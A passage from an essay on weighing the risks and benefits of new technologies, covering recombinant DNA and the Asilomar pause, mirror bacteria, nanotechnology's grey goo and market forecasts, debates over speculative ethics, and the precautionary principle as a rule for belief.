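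Most of these numbers would be guesses, but Stich noticed that scientists can measure escape and survival. In the example, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000, so the total probability cannot be higher than that, even if the experiment were certain to create a deadly organism that would beat its rivals. For creation and competition, Stich would use the highest estimates that informed scientists could responsibly defend. If the benefits outweigh the risk at those estimates, people with lower estimates will reach the same conclusion.

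A risk limit that looks small for one experiment may be uncomfortably high for a whole field. Over 10,000 experiments, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per experiment allows up to a 10 per cent chance of at least one epidemic. With the full estimate of 1 in a billion per experiment, that chance would be 1 in 100,000.

Stich simply says to multiply the probabilities, but this is valid only if each one is conditional on the events before it. Ignoring that condition can change the result greatly. NIH thought bacteria were most likely to leave a laboratory inside a worker. A bacterium that leaves in a worker's gut has already survived conditions that kill weaker ones, so it is probably hardier than average. Suppose the 1 in 1,000 figure for survival came from tests on typical bacteria, but 1 in 20 of those that escape can survive outside. The chance of both escape and survival is then 1 in 2,000, fifty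 times the earlier limit.

A test on harmless *E. coli* may also underestimate how well a dangerous strain survives, if the gene that makes the strain dangerous also helps it live. NIH also considered whether a dying bacterium could release its DNA and a cell in a person or animal could take it up. The bacterium would not need to survive outside or compete with anything, so a limit based on its survival would not cover this risk. An analyst would have to add the probabilities of each separate route to harm.

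Stich thought that no experiment could estimate the chance of getting nitrogen-fixing wheat. That may be true of the overall chance, but getting the wheat also depends on several steps. Biologists must move all the necessary bacterial genes into wheat, the genes must work there, the plants must still yield well, and the seed must cost farmers less than the fertiliser it saves. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 1 in 2, 1 in 5, 1 in 2 and 1 in 2, the chance of success is 1 in 40. Experiments on bacterial genes in plant cells would put a limit on the chance of the benefit, just as tests of escape and survival put one on the chance of the harm.

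Biologists who want the wheat, however, can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 1 in 40 chance, would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because whatever stops one team may also stop the next. A promoter who relies on persistence therefore needs a reason to think that later attempts will avoid the earlier obstacle. Laboratory staff, by contrast, try to block every step that could lead to an epidemic, although they too repeat the experiment many times.

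### Polyoma virus in bacteria

The fear about tumour viruses was specific enough to test. Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin at NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. They joined a single copy of the virus's DNA to a plasmid and grew it in a weakened strain of *E. coli*. Then they fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. The team reported in 1979 that none of these mice caught polyoma.

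This result would mean very little if polyoma DNA could not infect a mouse without the rest of the virus, so the team also tested the bare DNA. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less could infect a mouse, although the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, were not infected. The DNA was therefore dangerous if it reached the right cells, but neither eating it nor carrying the bacteria seemed to deliver it to them.

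An earlier experiment on a plant virus supported the same conclusion. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues copied the virus's DNA in bacteria and found that the resulting plasmid did not infect test plants (*Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, 1977).

Growing the DNA in bacteria does not make it harmless, though. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, plasmids with the complete polyoma DNA efficiently transformed rat cells in a dish, meaning the cells began to grow somewhat like cancer cells. The mice were safe because the DNA did not get into their cells in a working form. The polyoma results are therefore good evidence about one route to harm, but much weaker evidence about the risks from bacteria that make a toxin or displace useful microbes in the soil.

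This was also the kind of experiment that Berg and colleagues had asked scientists to postpone in 1974, because it joined animal-virus DNA to a bacterial plasmid. Unlike a permanent ban, the pause did not prevent the test that did most to calm the fear, because it was temporary and came with a request for research on the hazards.

NIH began to relax its rules in a revision that took effect at the start of 1979. Further revisions followed, and within a few years most work with laboratory strains of *E. coli* needed only ordinary precautions.

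### Which benefits arrived

American regulators approved human insulin from bacteria in 1982. Insulin from pigs and cattle was already keeping diabetics alive, so the main gain was a secure supply of the human hormone. Regulators approved recombinant growth hormone in 1985 and recombinant clotting factor VIII, made in animal cells rather than bacteria, in 1992.

Some of the value of these products was a surprise. Growth hormone had previously come from corpses, and in 1985 doctors learned that it had given some patients a fatal brain disease. Clotting factor from donated blood had infected thousands of people with HIV. NIH had predicted in 1976 that the most significant results would probably arise in unexpected ways, which supports promoters who wanted some credit for benefits nobody could yet name.

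Recombinant DNA partly fulfilled the hope of treating cancer. It led to several cancer drugs and a hepatitis B vaccine that prevents many liver cancers, but not to a general cure. Nitrogen-fixing wheat has not reached farms after half a century. The promises that came true soonest only required cells in a tank to make a familiar protein. The wheat required many bacterial genes to work together inside a plant, and biologists could already have seen in 1976 that this would take more steps.

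### What a safe record proves

No epidemic is known to have come from a bacterium with recombinant DNA. That could be because the bacteria were never dangerous, or because they were dangerous and containment worked. According to Time, the chemist John Abelson pointed out in 1977 that five years of research had produced no reported infection. Researchers had spent much of that time under a moratorium or strict rules, so his observation could not show that the rules were unnecessary.

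Even without that problem, a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If n similar and independent experiments produce no accident, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of an accident in each is about 3/n. After 10,000 safe experiments, the true chance could still be about 1 in 3,300. In the invented example above, measuring escape and survival gave a limit of 1 in 100,000, about thirty times lower, without requiring 10,000 risky experiments.

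The safety record since NIH relaxed the rules is better evidence, because researchers have done a vast amount of gene splicing at ordinary lab benches over those decades, and any common danger should have appeared. This record supports the view that most of the early containment was stricter than necessary. It does not show that the people at Asilomar made a mistake, since nobody had these results in 1975. It also does not show that the experiments that remained under tight control, such as those with genes from the deadliest microbes, would be safe under looser rules.

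### Mirror bacteria

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary and discussed, among other topics, mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout.

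In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports. They feared that the bacteria would evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves, and that they do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

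Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life argued in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that research to develop it should stop unless "compelling evidence emerges" that the risks are acceptable. This is a heavier burden of proof than the one Berg and colleagues set in 1974, when adequate containment would have been enough to end the pause. But the group that gave the warning has taken on some of the burden of production by holding meetings to evaluate the risks through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the National Academies to run a workshop on the subject.

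Stich's chain is less reassuring for mirror bacteria than it was for *E. coli*. In the 1970s people could expect an altered bacterium to lose to its natural rivals. Scientists who warn about mirror bacteria think predators and immune systems might fail to recognise them, so competition may be the step that favours the bacteria. Their main obstacle is food, because many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness. But The Biologist adds that freedom from predators might make up for scarce food, and that someone could engineer the bacteria to eat more of what is available. Growing ordinary bacteria on nutrients without handedness would be a useful test, but the result would not set an upper limit on the risk from a bacterium engineered to eat more kinds of nutrients.

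Giving up mirror bacteria also seems to sacrifice fewer benefits than giving up gene splicing would have. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, mentions that mirror molecules might lead to better medicines. Chemists can make them without living mirror cells, and the scientists who gave the warning want that work to continue. At the 2025 meeting, nobody argued that the potential benefits of making mirror life outweighed the risks. In contrast, critics of the 1970s moratorium could point to insulin, which seemed to need the disputed technique.

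By late 2026 both the harms and the benefits were still untested. Mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November, when Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (2026) described a possible way to detect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists put them more than ten years away. In June, Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026) reported that others were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States work openly with China, because a mirror bacterium made anywhere could threaten everyone.

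Researchers could put polyoma DNA into a weakened bacterium and test its effects on mice. The equivalent test for a mirror bacterium would require making one, which is the step to avoid if the warning is right. Evidence that could meet the burden will therefore have to come from studying parts of the causal chain, such as how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. Even then, researchers would have to decide which mirror components are safe to make, because some that would help test the danger would also help someone build the organism.

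## Nanotechnology and the demand that imagined futures be plausible

Biologists could already splice genes when people began to argue about recombinant DNA. In nanotechnology, the fiercest argument was about machines that nobody knew how to build, so people also argued about whether such machines were worth discussing at all.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized his idea of "assemblers", molecular devices that would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time. An assembler could also build another assembler, and his most extreme predictions follow from that. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine becomes about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. The first would be very expensive to develop, but the rest would cost little more than their raw materials and energy.

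Frauenfelder's short review of the book noted that such a workforce might repair damaged cells, make food out of garbage and sunlight, and clean up toxic waste. But the same doubling would be a disaster if the machines got loose. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything could turn the living world to dust within days. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

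The fear of grey goo depends on more steps than the hope of manufacturing with assemblers. A factory can supply its assemblers with purified chemicals and power, but grey goo would have to find food and energy outdoors and outcompete the organisms there. Drexler, in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, later added that machines that do not copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things. Manufacturers would therefore have no reason to do the hard work of building a runaway replicator. This is a good argument against the fear of an accident, but it is weaker against the fear of sabotage, because someone who wants a weapon may have a reason to build one.

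### What official bodies said about replicators

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that nanoscale self-replicating machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or companies. They worried more about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which people were already making, and advised factories and laboratories to treat these as if they were hazardous.

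Two years later, a committee of American scientists examined the hopeful half of Drexler's premise in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Self-assembling molecules can already form materials and simple devices, but self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so they accumulate. If one part in a million goes in wrongly, an object with a million parts has about a 37 per cent chance of being perfect, and one with ten million parts has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by sorting and correcting as they go.

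The committee saw a wide gap between laboratory results and manufacturing computers or buildings cheaply from molecules. It acknowledged technical arguments that engineers could eventually close the gap. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, welcomed the result as a call for experiments.

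Doubts about error rates count equally against the promised abundance and the grey goo. Yet Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (August 2004) judged the goo "probably wide of the mark" but said radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits. These judgements can be consistent, because the goo requires extra steps and many of the benefits do not need self-replicating machines. But anyone who relies on that difference should still explain how the beneficial machines would work.

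### The trillion-dollar market

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, predicted that worldwide sales of nanotechnology products would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. The forecast soon appeared in business plans and funding applications, and consulting firms produced larger ones. In 2004 Lux Research forecast $2.6 trillion by 2014, about 15 per cent of the world's manufacturing output. A National Research Council committee wrote that it "could not verify the basis" for Lux's estimates. By Lux's own count, 92 per cent of nanotechnology revenue in 2004 came from established materials and processes, such as strong alloys and ordinary microchips.

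In February 2014 NSF announced that the world had reached its target two years early. The statement, published in Lab Manager as *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, put revenue from "nano-enabled" products at $339 billion in 2010 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. Lux produced the figures with partial funding from NSF. Revenue would have had to more than double in 2014 to meet Lux's own forecast for that year.

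The total depends almost entirely on what one counts. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains that forecasters included the full price of any product with a nanoscale ingredient. A $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial added $100 to the market, and a car with nanoparticles in one component added the price of the car. A narrower forecast, which Nanowerk (2010) reported and thought more honest, put the 2015 market at $26 billion. NSF's figure was nearly 40 times larger. The broad totals have kept growing. Roco (2023), the NSF adviser who proposed the American nanotechnology programme, gives an estimate in *NNI at 20 years* of about $3 trillion for 2020, covering products that need nanotechnology to be competitive. In the target year, the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015) stated that data on revenues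 and market share were not available.

If a critic counted harms in the same way, every death in a car with a nanoparticle coating would be a "nano-enabled" death, and the total would be alarming but meaningless. The useful figure, for harm or benefit, is the difference that the nanoparticles make.

Comparing the trillion-dollar market forecasts with grey goo is a poor way to test whether officials were credulous about benefits and strict about harms. The standards did differ somewhat, since the academies wanted evidence that replicators were possible, while NSF declared success using a count that could include almost any modern product. But the forecasts covered coatings, chips and drugs, not Drexler's machines. They are better compared with the toxicity of nanoparticles, which the academies took seriously, and grey goo with the promise of cheap, abundant goods, which the American committee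 treated as unproven.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

Matching the claims properly does not settle whether anyone should spend time on the extreme ones. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann argued that people mostly should not. He described how a harmless conditional can turn into an assumption. Someone might say, "if we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder". A little later the "if" is dropped, and anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is treated as an accomplice to murder. People now seem to have a duty to support the research, even though the treatment has become no more likely.

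Fears develop in the same way. Someone says that machines would threaten privacy if they could read minds, and soon lawyers are meeting to discuss how to protect people's thoughts from brain scanners. Nordmann criticized enthusiasts and opponents alike, because writing at length against an imaginary technology also helps to make it seem real.

Nordmann also considered ethical concern a scarce resource. Doctors were already using electrodes deep in the brain to treat tremor and severe depression, and the current could instantly change a patient's mood. He thought this needed attention far more than machines controlled by pure thought did. According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, he opened a meeting near Edinburgh on the ethics of human enhancement by explaining that he was not really in favour of studying the subject.

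The scarcity argument rests on the factual claim that attention to remote futures comes at the expense of present problems. Drexler made the same complaint about grey goo, which he thought had distracted people from serious issues. Neither complaint was backed by measurements of the effect, though, and a lurid scenario may also attract people who would otherwise have ignored nanotechnology.

Third, Nordmann distinguished physical from technical possibility. A thing is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. The Green Liberal Democrats' *Will grey goo take over the world?* reports the astronomer Martin Rees as saying that grey goo breaks no known physical law. He could be right even if no engineer ever manages to make any. Likewise, a promoter who says "physics allows it" about a machine that repairs every cell in an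 ageing body has not shown that people can build one.

He contrasted this with global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend, which required no new inventions or breakthroughs, was real, and then looked for ways to slow it rather than holding conferences on the ethics of living under water. For new technologies, he wanted people to stop asking what the future will bring and instead ask why they should accept a particular promise now, how credible it is, and whether it solves a problem they already recognise.

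### The case for studying improbable futures

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the amount of speculation is a distraction. She thought that ethicists should choose the work that does most to protect or promote what is valuable, and that this will sometimes mean studying unlikely events with enormous consequences. If they wait until a technology is probable, scientists will have to make the early decisions without ethical guidance. She also pointed out that a rule that admits only "credible" threats can be less cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts even a small chance of a huge loss.

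In her reply, she accepts that attention is scarce and asks how to allocate it. In an example with invented numbers, one problem has a 50 per cent chance of arising and would do 100 units of harm. If a year's work now would prevent a tenth of that harm, its expected benefit is 5 units. A second problem has a 1 per cent chance of arising but would do 10,000 units of harm. If a year's work would also prevent a tenth of that harm, its expected benefit is 10 units, and the remote problem should come first. But if nobody knows enough about the second problem to prevent more than a hundredth of the harm, the expected benefit is at most 1 unit. The same calculation applies to a remote cure that early work might bring closer.

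Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, doubts that early thinking about a technology has much practical use. Ethicists imagine a perfectly safe pill that removes fatigue and ask whether surgeons should have to take it. They may learn something about professional duty from the answer, but a medical college cannot use it to decide what to say about modafinil, a real drug that has side effects and affects people differently. Maslen concludes that the more people have to guess about a technology, the more they should keep to theoretical conclusions. Armin Grunwald similarly holds that speculation is worthwhile if people are clear about how little they know, but that it is not yet applied ethics.

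Hansson quotes other defenders of speculation who list gas streetlights, telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers as things that people once thought impossible or impractical. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only inventions that worked and leaves out ideas that failed, such as polywater, which never existed.

### How the filter has done

Nordmann named enough futures in 2007 for readers to check some of them now.

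| Imagined future | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2020, paralysed people use brain-machine links to communicate as fast as others talk | This did not happen by 2020. In 2023 a Stanford team reported 62 words a minute, against about 160 in ordinary conversation. |
| Machines read minds and invade privacy | No machine can read thoughts at will, but Colorado and California passed laws to protect neural data in 2024. |
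| Molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years | Nobody has built it. The period runs until 2057. |
| Medicine extends life indefinitely | No treatment does this. |
| Machines act so independently that criminal codes must hold them responsible | AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, but the law still blames people and companies. |
| Human-level AI arrives within 50 years of 2006 | AI is far closer to this than Nordmann expected. |

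The forecast about brain-machine links is a good example of the reasoning Nordmann disliked. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and the draft minutes of a workshop suggested that similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. The speed in 2020 would have been about 170 bits a minute if it had kept rising by the same amount each year, or about 1.4 million if it had kept multiplying by the same factor, and two measurements were not enough to show which to expect. Nordmann also objected that no existing trend led from operating a device to transmitting thoughts. The Stanford team instead decoded the brain signals for moving the mouth and tongue, which was enough to give a paralysed patient much of what had been forecast.

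The hardest case for Nordmann is artificial intelligence. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could prove false, so people should also consider the possibility that intelligent machines will exist within 50 years. Nordmann took this as an inference from "we cannot be sure it is impossible" to "we should take it seriously", and called the prospect incredible. Twenty years later, AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still argue over what "human-level" means, but Bostrom was right that the possibility deserved attention.

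However, Bostrom could be right about AI even if the argument Nordmann attacked was bad. Any picture of 2050 without teleportation also makes an assumption that could prove false, but this is no reason to prepare for teleportation. Better support for Bostrom's conclusion was available, since human brains show that matter can think and computers had been getting cheaper for decades.

One success is also limited evidence about the filter as a whole. Suppose a good filter rejects only futures with a 2 per cent chance of coming true, while a bad one rejects futures with a 20 per cent chance. If the six cases are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is about 11 per cent with the good filter and 74 per cent with the bad one. If AI counts as a success, that result is between six and seven times as likely with the bad filter. A reader who initially thought the filter ten times more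 likely to be good than bad should still lean slightly towards good, but with much less confidence. The stakes in the AI case are also very high.

Nordmann also suggested recognising reasonable extrapolations by checking whether the vision justifies research that somebody is already funding. AI might well have passed this test, since researchers had been trying to reproduce human intelligence in machines since the 1950s. He may have erred more in how he applied the test to AI than in the test itself.

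### A filter for hopes and fears alike

Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives a more exact condition for taking an imagined future seriously, which is that it must be a "realistic possibility". He was writing about how technology might change people's values, but the notion applies more widely. Existing knowledge must not rule the possibility out, and there must be some positive evidence for it, such as a mechanism that scientists understand or a precedent. In his example from climate science, the geological record of mass extinctions and sudden temperature shifts is a reason to take the prospect of radical change seriously. A possibility that is not realistic now may become so later.

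This test gives a mixed result for Drexler's machines. Every living cell is a precedent for molecular machinery that copies itself, which supports the hoped-for benefits and the feared harms equally. But bacteria have been copying themselves for billions of years without reducing the living world to dust, which counts against the grey goo scenario. Drexler would reply that engineers can use designs that evolution never found, which is why he compared leaves with solar cells. But appealing to designs that nobody has found is again appealing to physical possibility, which would support miraculous benefits just as well.

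Some true surprises will fail any plausibility test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had measured a loss, but they had a mechanism, so their warning would have passed. A prediction of the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985 would have failed, because the hole depended on reactions on icy clouds that the models of the time left out. Benefits can surprise people too. In 2005 scientists could explain how tiny particles might carry drugs into cells, but nobody could have known that such particles would deliver vaccines in a pandemic fifteen years later. A test loose enough to pass every true surprise would also have to pass polywater and teleportation.

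It is therefore better to make the filter temporary than to loosen it. A claim would need a mechanism or a close precedent before anyone treated it as a reason to fund, ban or delay something. A claim that is merely physically possible would go on a list, along with the missing step and the result that would show someone had achieved that step. For Drexler's machines, the result might be a device that builds a working copy of itself from simple chemicals. Anyone who saw that happen should reconsider both the promised abundance and the feared grey goo together. Keeping such a list takes very little attention, which partly addresses Nordmann's worry about scarcity.

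Hopster adds that people who use such scenarios to guide decisions should look especially for realistic possibilities that would do serious harm. The requirement that a scenario be realistic cannot justify that preference, because it applies equally to hopes and fears. A promoter whose claim has a mechanism as good as the critic's can fairly ask why the critic's claim should be considered first.

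## Whether harm is more probable than benefit to begin with

The critic might answer that untested changes usually do more harm than good. If so, someone who knows only that a technology is new should expect harm, before considering how bad the harm would be or what avoiding it would require.

### More ways to miss than to hit

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a version of this argument in the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He compared an experiment with an unknown result to a shot at a target, which can hit in only one way but miss in countless ways. Evolution has the same poor odds, but it makes small changes and can continue despite many failures for each success. Modern technology makes large changes quickly, often to things everyone depends on. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains that Jonas also thought humanity had a supreme duty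 to preserve intact what past evolution had left it.

A hypothetical machine has ten dials, each with ten settings, only one of which is right. Eight of the dials are set correctly. Someone who cannot read the labels picks a dial at random and turns it to a different setting, also at random. The chance of spoiling a correct dial is 80 per cent. To improve the machine, the person must pick one of the two wrong dials and then the one right setting out of the nine others. The chance of that is 2/10 × 1/9, or about 2 per cent, so harm is 36 times as likely as benefit. In the remaining cases, a wrong dial stays wrong.

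The argument weakens when the machine is already working badly, though perhaps less than one would expect. If only two of the ten dials are right, harm is still more than twice as likely as benefit, and the odds do not become even until only one is right.

The dials exaggerate the danger of small changes, because a setting that is nearly right is as bad as any other wrong one. In a room that is five degrees too cold, a random change of half a degree is as likely to help as to hurt. The statistician Ronald Fisher extended this to living things with many traits in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). If a creature has n traits and is a distance d from the best combination, a random step of size r improves it with a probability of about

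1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 100 traits, a step one-fiftieth of the way to the best combination has a 46 per cent chance of helping. A step one-fifth of the way has a 16 per cent chance, and a step two-fifths of the way only about 2 per cent. Jonas was therefore right to worry about large random changes, but small ones are close to an even bet unless the system is already near its best.

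Engineers do not choose changes at random, and they throw away versions that fail. Suppose somebody makes 1,000 random changes to copies of the machine with eight correct dials. About 800 make it worse and 22 make it better. A test that catches 99 per cent of the harmful changes and passes 90 per cent of the helpful ones lets through 8 harmful and 20 helpful changes, so benefit is now more likely than harm. If the test catches only 90 per cent of the harmful changes, 80 of them get through and harm is again more likely, by four to one. The odds for a tested technology therefore depend heavily on how well the tests detect harm. A two-year trial, for example, would not have detected the cancers that asbestos causes decades after exposure.

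Drugs are carefully designed and then tested, yet about nine in ten that enter human trials never reach the market, so Jonas was right that successes are rare. But more of these drugs fail because they do too little good than because they are unsafe. The many ways a technology can fail are a good reason to doubt a promised benefit, but they are a reason to expect harm only where failure is likely to damage something.

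Many feared harms would also happen only if something worked. A random change to a gut microbe is far more likely to cripple it than to make it a successful killer, and a grey goo machine would have to do several difficult things well. If failure is more likely than success, as Jonas argues, these harms are less probable. The same reasoning implies that a harm is more probable when it consists of a breakdown, such as the collapse of a fishery after people introduce a new species.

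### Sickle cell and the paradox of precaution

Genes that cause disease are a hard case for both sides. The philosopher Walter Glannon urged people to pause before extending human life on a broad scale, partly because a gene that causes one disease may protect against another. One copy of the sickle cell gene variant protects against malaria, while two copies cause sickle cell disease. Someone who removed the variant without knowing about malaria would also remove that protection. But the protection doesn't help people who live where there is no malaria. Evolution also favours traits that help creatures reproduce, even if those traits make them ill later.

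Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, objected that thousands of people would die of sickle cell disease during a pause. Caution would then cause the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, which they called the paradox of precaution. *Precautions & nature* makes a similar objection to the strongest forms of the precautionary principle. It grants that interfering with natural processes can be hazardous, but argues that regulation also creates risks, so the principle forbids the same steps it requires.

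This is a strict contradiction only if the principle counts deaths during the pause as harms to prevent. A principle that covers only the harms of new activities avoids the contradiction, but its supporters must explain why deaths from an existing disease count for less. These deaths also matter when comparing probabilities, because they are close to certain if nothing changes, while the harm from a new treatment may be speculative.

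In December 2023 American regulators approved a treatment that edits the blood stem cells of people with sickle cell disease. It does not alter their eggs or sperm, so the sickle cell variant stays in the population. Doctors could help these patients without making the inherited change that worried Glannon because they knew what to edit.

### Giving evidence of harm extra weight

Another argument would tilt belief towards harm by changing how people weigh evidence. Harris and Holm call this the epistemic precautionary principle, meaning one that governs belief instead of action. In its milder form, if an activity threatens serious harm that nobody can reverse or remedy, any evidence of that harm counts X times as much as it normally would, where X is greater than 1. (In its extreme form, promoters must prove that the activity will never cause the harm. Harris and Holm call this incoherent,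 since nobody can examine every future case.)

Harris and Holm object that a systematic discount on evidence from one side would leave people with many false beliefs over time. If each study of a pesticide has a two in three chance of being right, a study that points to harm should double the odds that the pesticide is harmful, and a study that points to safety should halve them. If the pesticide is safe, three of nine studies will typically point to harm and six to safety. Somebody who began with even odds should then end with odds of 1 to 8, an 11 per cent probability of harm.

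A regulator who counts each study that points to harm as two will quadruple the odds of harm each time, instead of doubling them. If the odds start even, and three studies point to harm while six point to benefit and each halve the odds, the odds are still even after all nine, and typically after ninety. If the regulator counts each harm study three times, the odds rise to 8 to 1 in favour of harm after nine studies, and more research only makes the regulator more certain of something false. A promoter who gives extra weight to evidence of benefit makes the same mistake in the other direction.

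The philosopher Per Sandin replied that nobody holds this principle as a rule about belief, and added that a set of beliefs with a few trivial errors could still be better than another if it contained more of the important truths. Holm answered in *Reply to Sandin* (2006) that people invoke precaution on important matters, so the errors would be important too. But overlooking a real danger is also an important error, and extra weight makes that error rarer. If the pesticide is harmful, six of the nine studies will typically point to harm, and double weight raises the odds of harm from 8:1 to 512:1.

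A regulator can get similar protection without misreading the studies. Suppose she weighs the evidence normally but restricts any pesticide with more than a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. After nine studies, she still puts the chance that the safe pesticide is harmful at 11 per cent, so she keeps it restricted. After eighteen typical studies the probability is about 1.5 per cent and she lifts the restriction, whereas the regulator who gives double weight to evidence of harm would never lift it.

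### Regulators, scientists and beliefs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea of giving predictions of harm extra weight to Jonas, who wanted people to listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of salvation. But in the passage reproduced in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Textblatt SS 2018* (2018), he calls this a practical rule, so it may concern what people do more than what they believe. According to *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, Jonas gives pessimistic predictions more weight, but not enough to override everything else. He called fear a useful first word in the search for what is good, but not the last. On that reading, fear helps people decide which dangers to investigate, and they can then weigh the results normally.

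In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), the philosopher Martin Peterson rejects precaution as a rule for medical decisions but argues that it can guide what people believe. He thinks decision makers, though not scientists, should care more about whether a belief is likely to protect human health than whether it is likely to be true. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his rule for belief includes a preference for false alarms over missed harms and a requirement to consider all expert views. The requirement does not favour either side.

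Peterson's limit keeps the distortion out of scientific journals, but acting on the distorted beliefs can still do harm. A regulator who overestimates the danger of one pesticide may push farmers towards a worse one. If she overestimates both dangers equally, her comparison of the two does not change, but she may spend money on reducing pesticide risks when it would save more lives elsewhere.

Stephen John distinguishes ordinary science, which aims at truth, from the science that regulators use to reduce harm. In *In Defence of Bad Science and Irrational Policies* (2010), he connects precaution with a suspicion of "full scientific certainty". He would let policy makers require more or less evidence depending on how serious a mistake would be. Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, describes John's example of British officials in the 1990s, who had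 to decide whether to accept that BSE, a cattle disease, caused a fatal brain disease in people. If they accepted it, they might have to slaughter millions of cattle.

John's rule can raise the amount of evidence required as well as lower it, because a false alarm about BSE would also have been expensive. As Juzaszek explains, the stakes affect only how much evidence is enough, while the evidence alone supports the belief, so John does not need to give any study extra weight. Harris and Holm also accept that people may require strong evidence before acting, or use a rule to settle ties, as courts do, so their objection does not apply to burdens of proof.

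Toxicologists keep safety margins separate from their estimates of danger. To set a limit for people, they often take the dose of a chemical that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. They can set this limit without believing that 1 milligram per kilogram is dangerous. But if a scientist includes a margin in her estimate of the danger without saying so, a cautious official may add another, and the limit will be stricter than either of them would have chosen.

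### Who ran the tests

People often distrust good news about a technology because its promoters ran the tests and chose what to publish. This is a sound reason to give a report less weight, and Bayes' rule shows how much less:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the product works) / P(report if it does not).

Suppose a trial gives a favourable result 80 per cent of the time if a product works and 20 per cent of the time if it does not. If a company runs one trial and always publishes the result, a favourable report is four times as likely when the product works as when it does not. Readers who began with even odds should then be 80 per cent confident that the product works.

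Now suppose readers know that the company runs five independent trials and publishes a single favourable one if it can. It will have a favourable trial to publish 99.97 per cent of the time if the product works, and 67 per cent of the time if it does not. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and readers should be only 60 per cent confident. With twenty trials, the report would be nearly worthless as evidence. This can happen even when nobody lies and the published trial is excellent.

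If the company had to publish all five results and only one was favourable, the odds that the product works would fall to 1 in 64. This is a strong argument for a burden of production that requires promoters to register their trials in advance. If readers know that the company would publish any success and it publishes nothing, they should be almost certain that the product does not work.

The same arithmetic applies to campaigners with an interest in alarm. If a group runs five tests for toxicity and publicises one alarming result, readers who began with even odds should be 60 per cent confident of harm rather than 80. Governments can have an interest in precaution too. When Sandin quoted the European Commission's view that experience was making the precautionary principle easier to apply, Holm gave it little weight because the European Union was relying on the principle in trade disputes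 at the time.

A warning deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of the people who give it. The biologists who asked for the 1974 pause were delaying their own research, so they would probably not have spoken up over a trivial danger. But a warning can also bring attention and research money.

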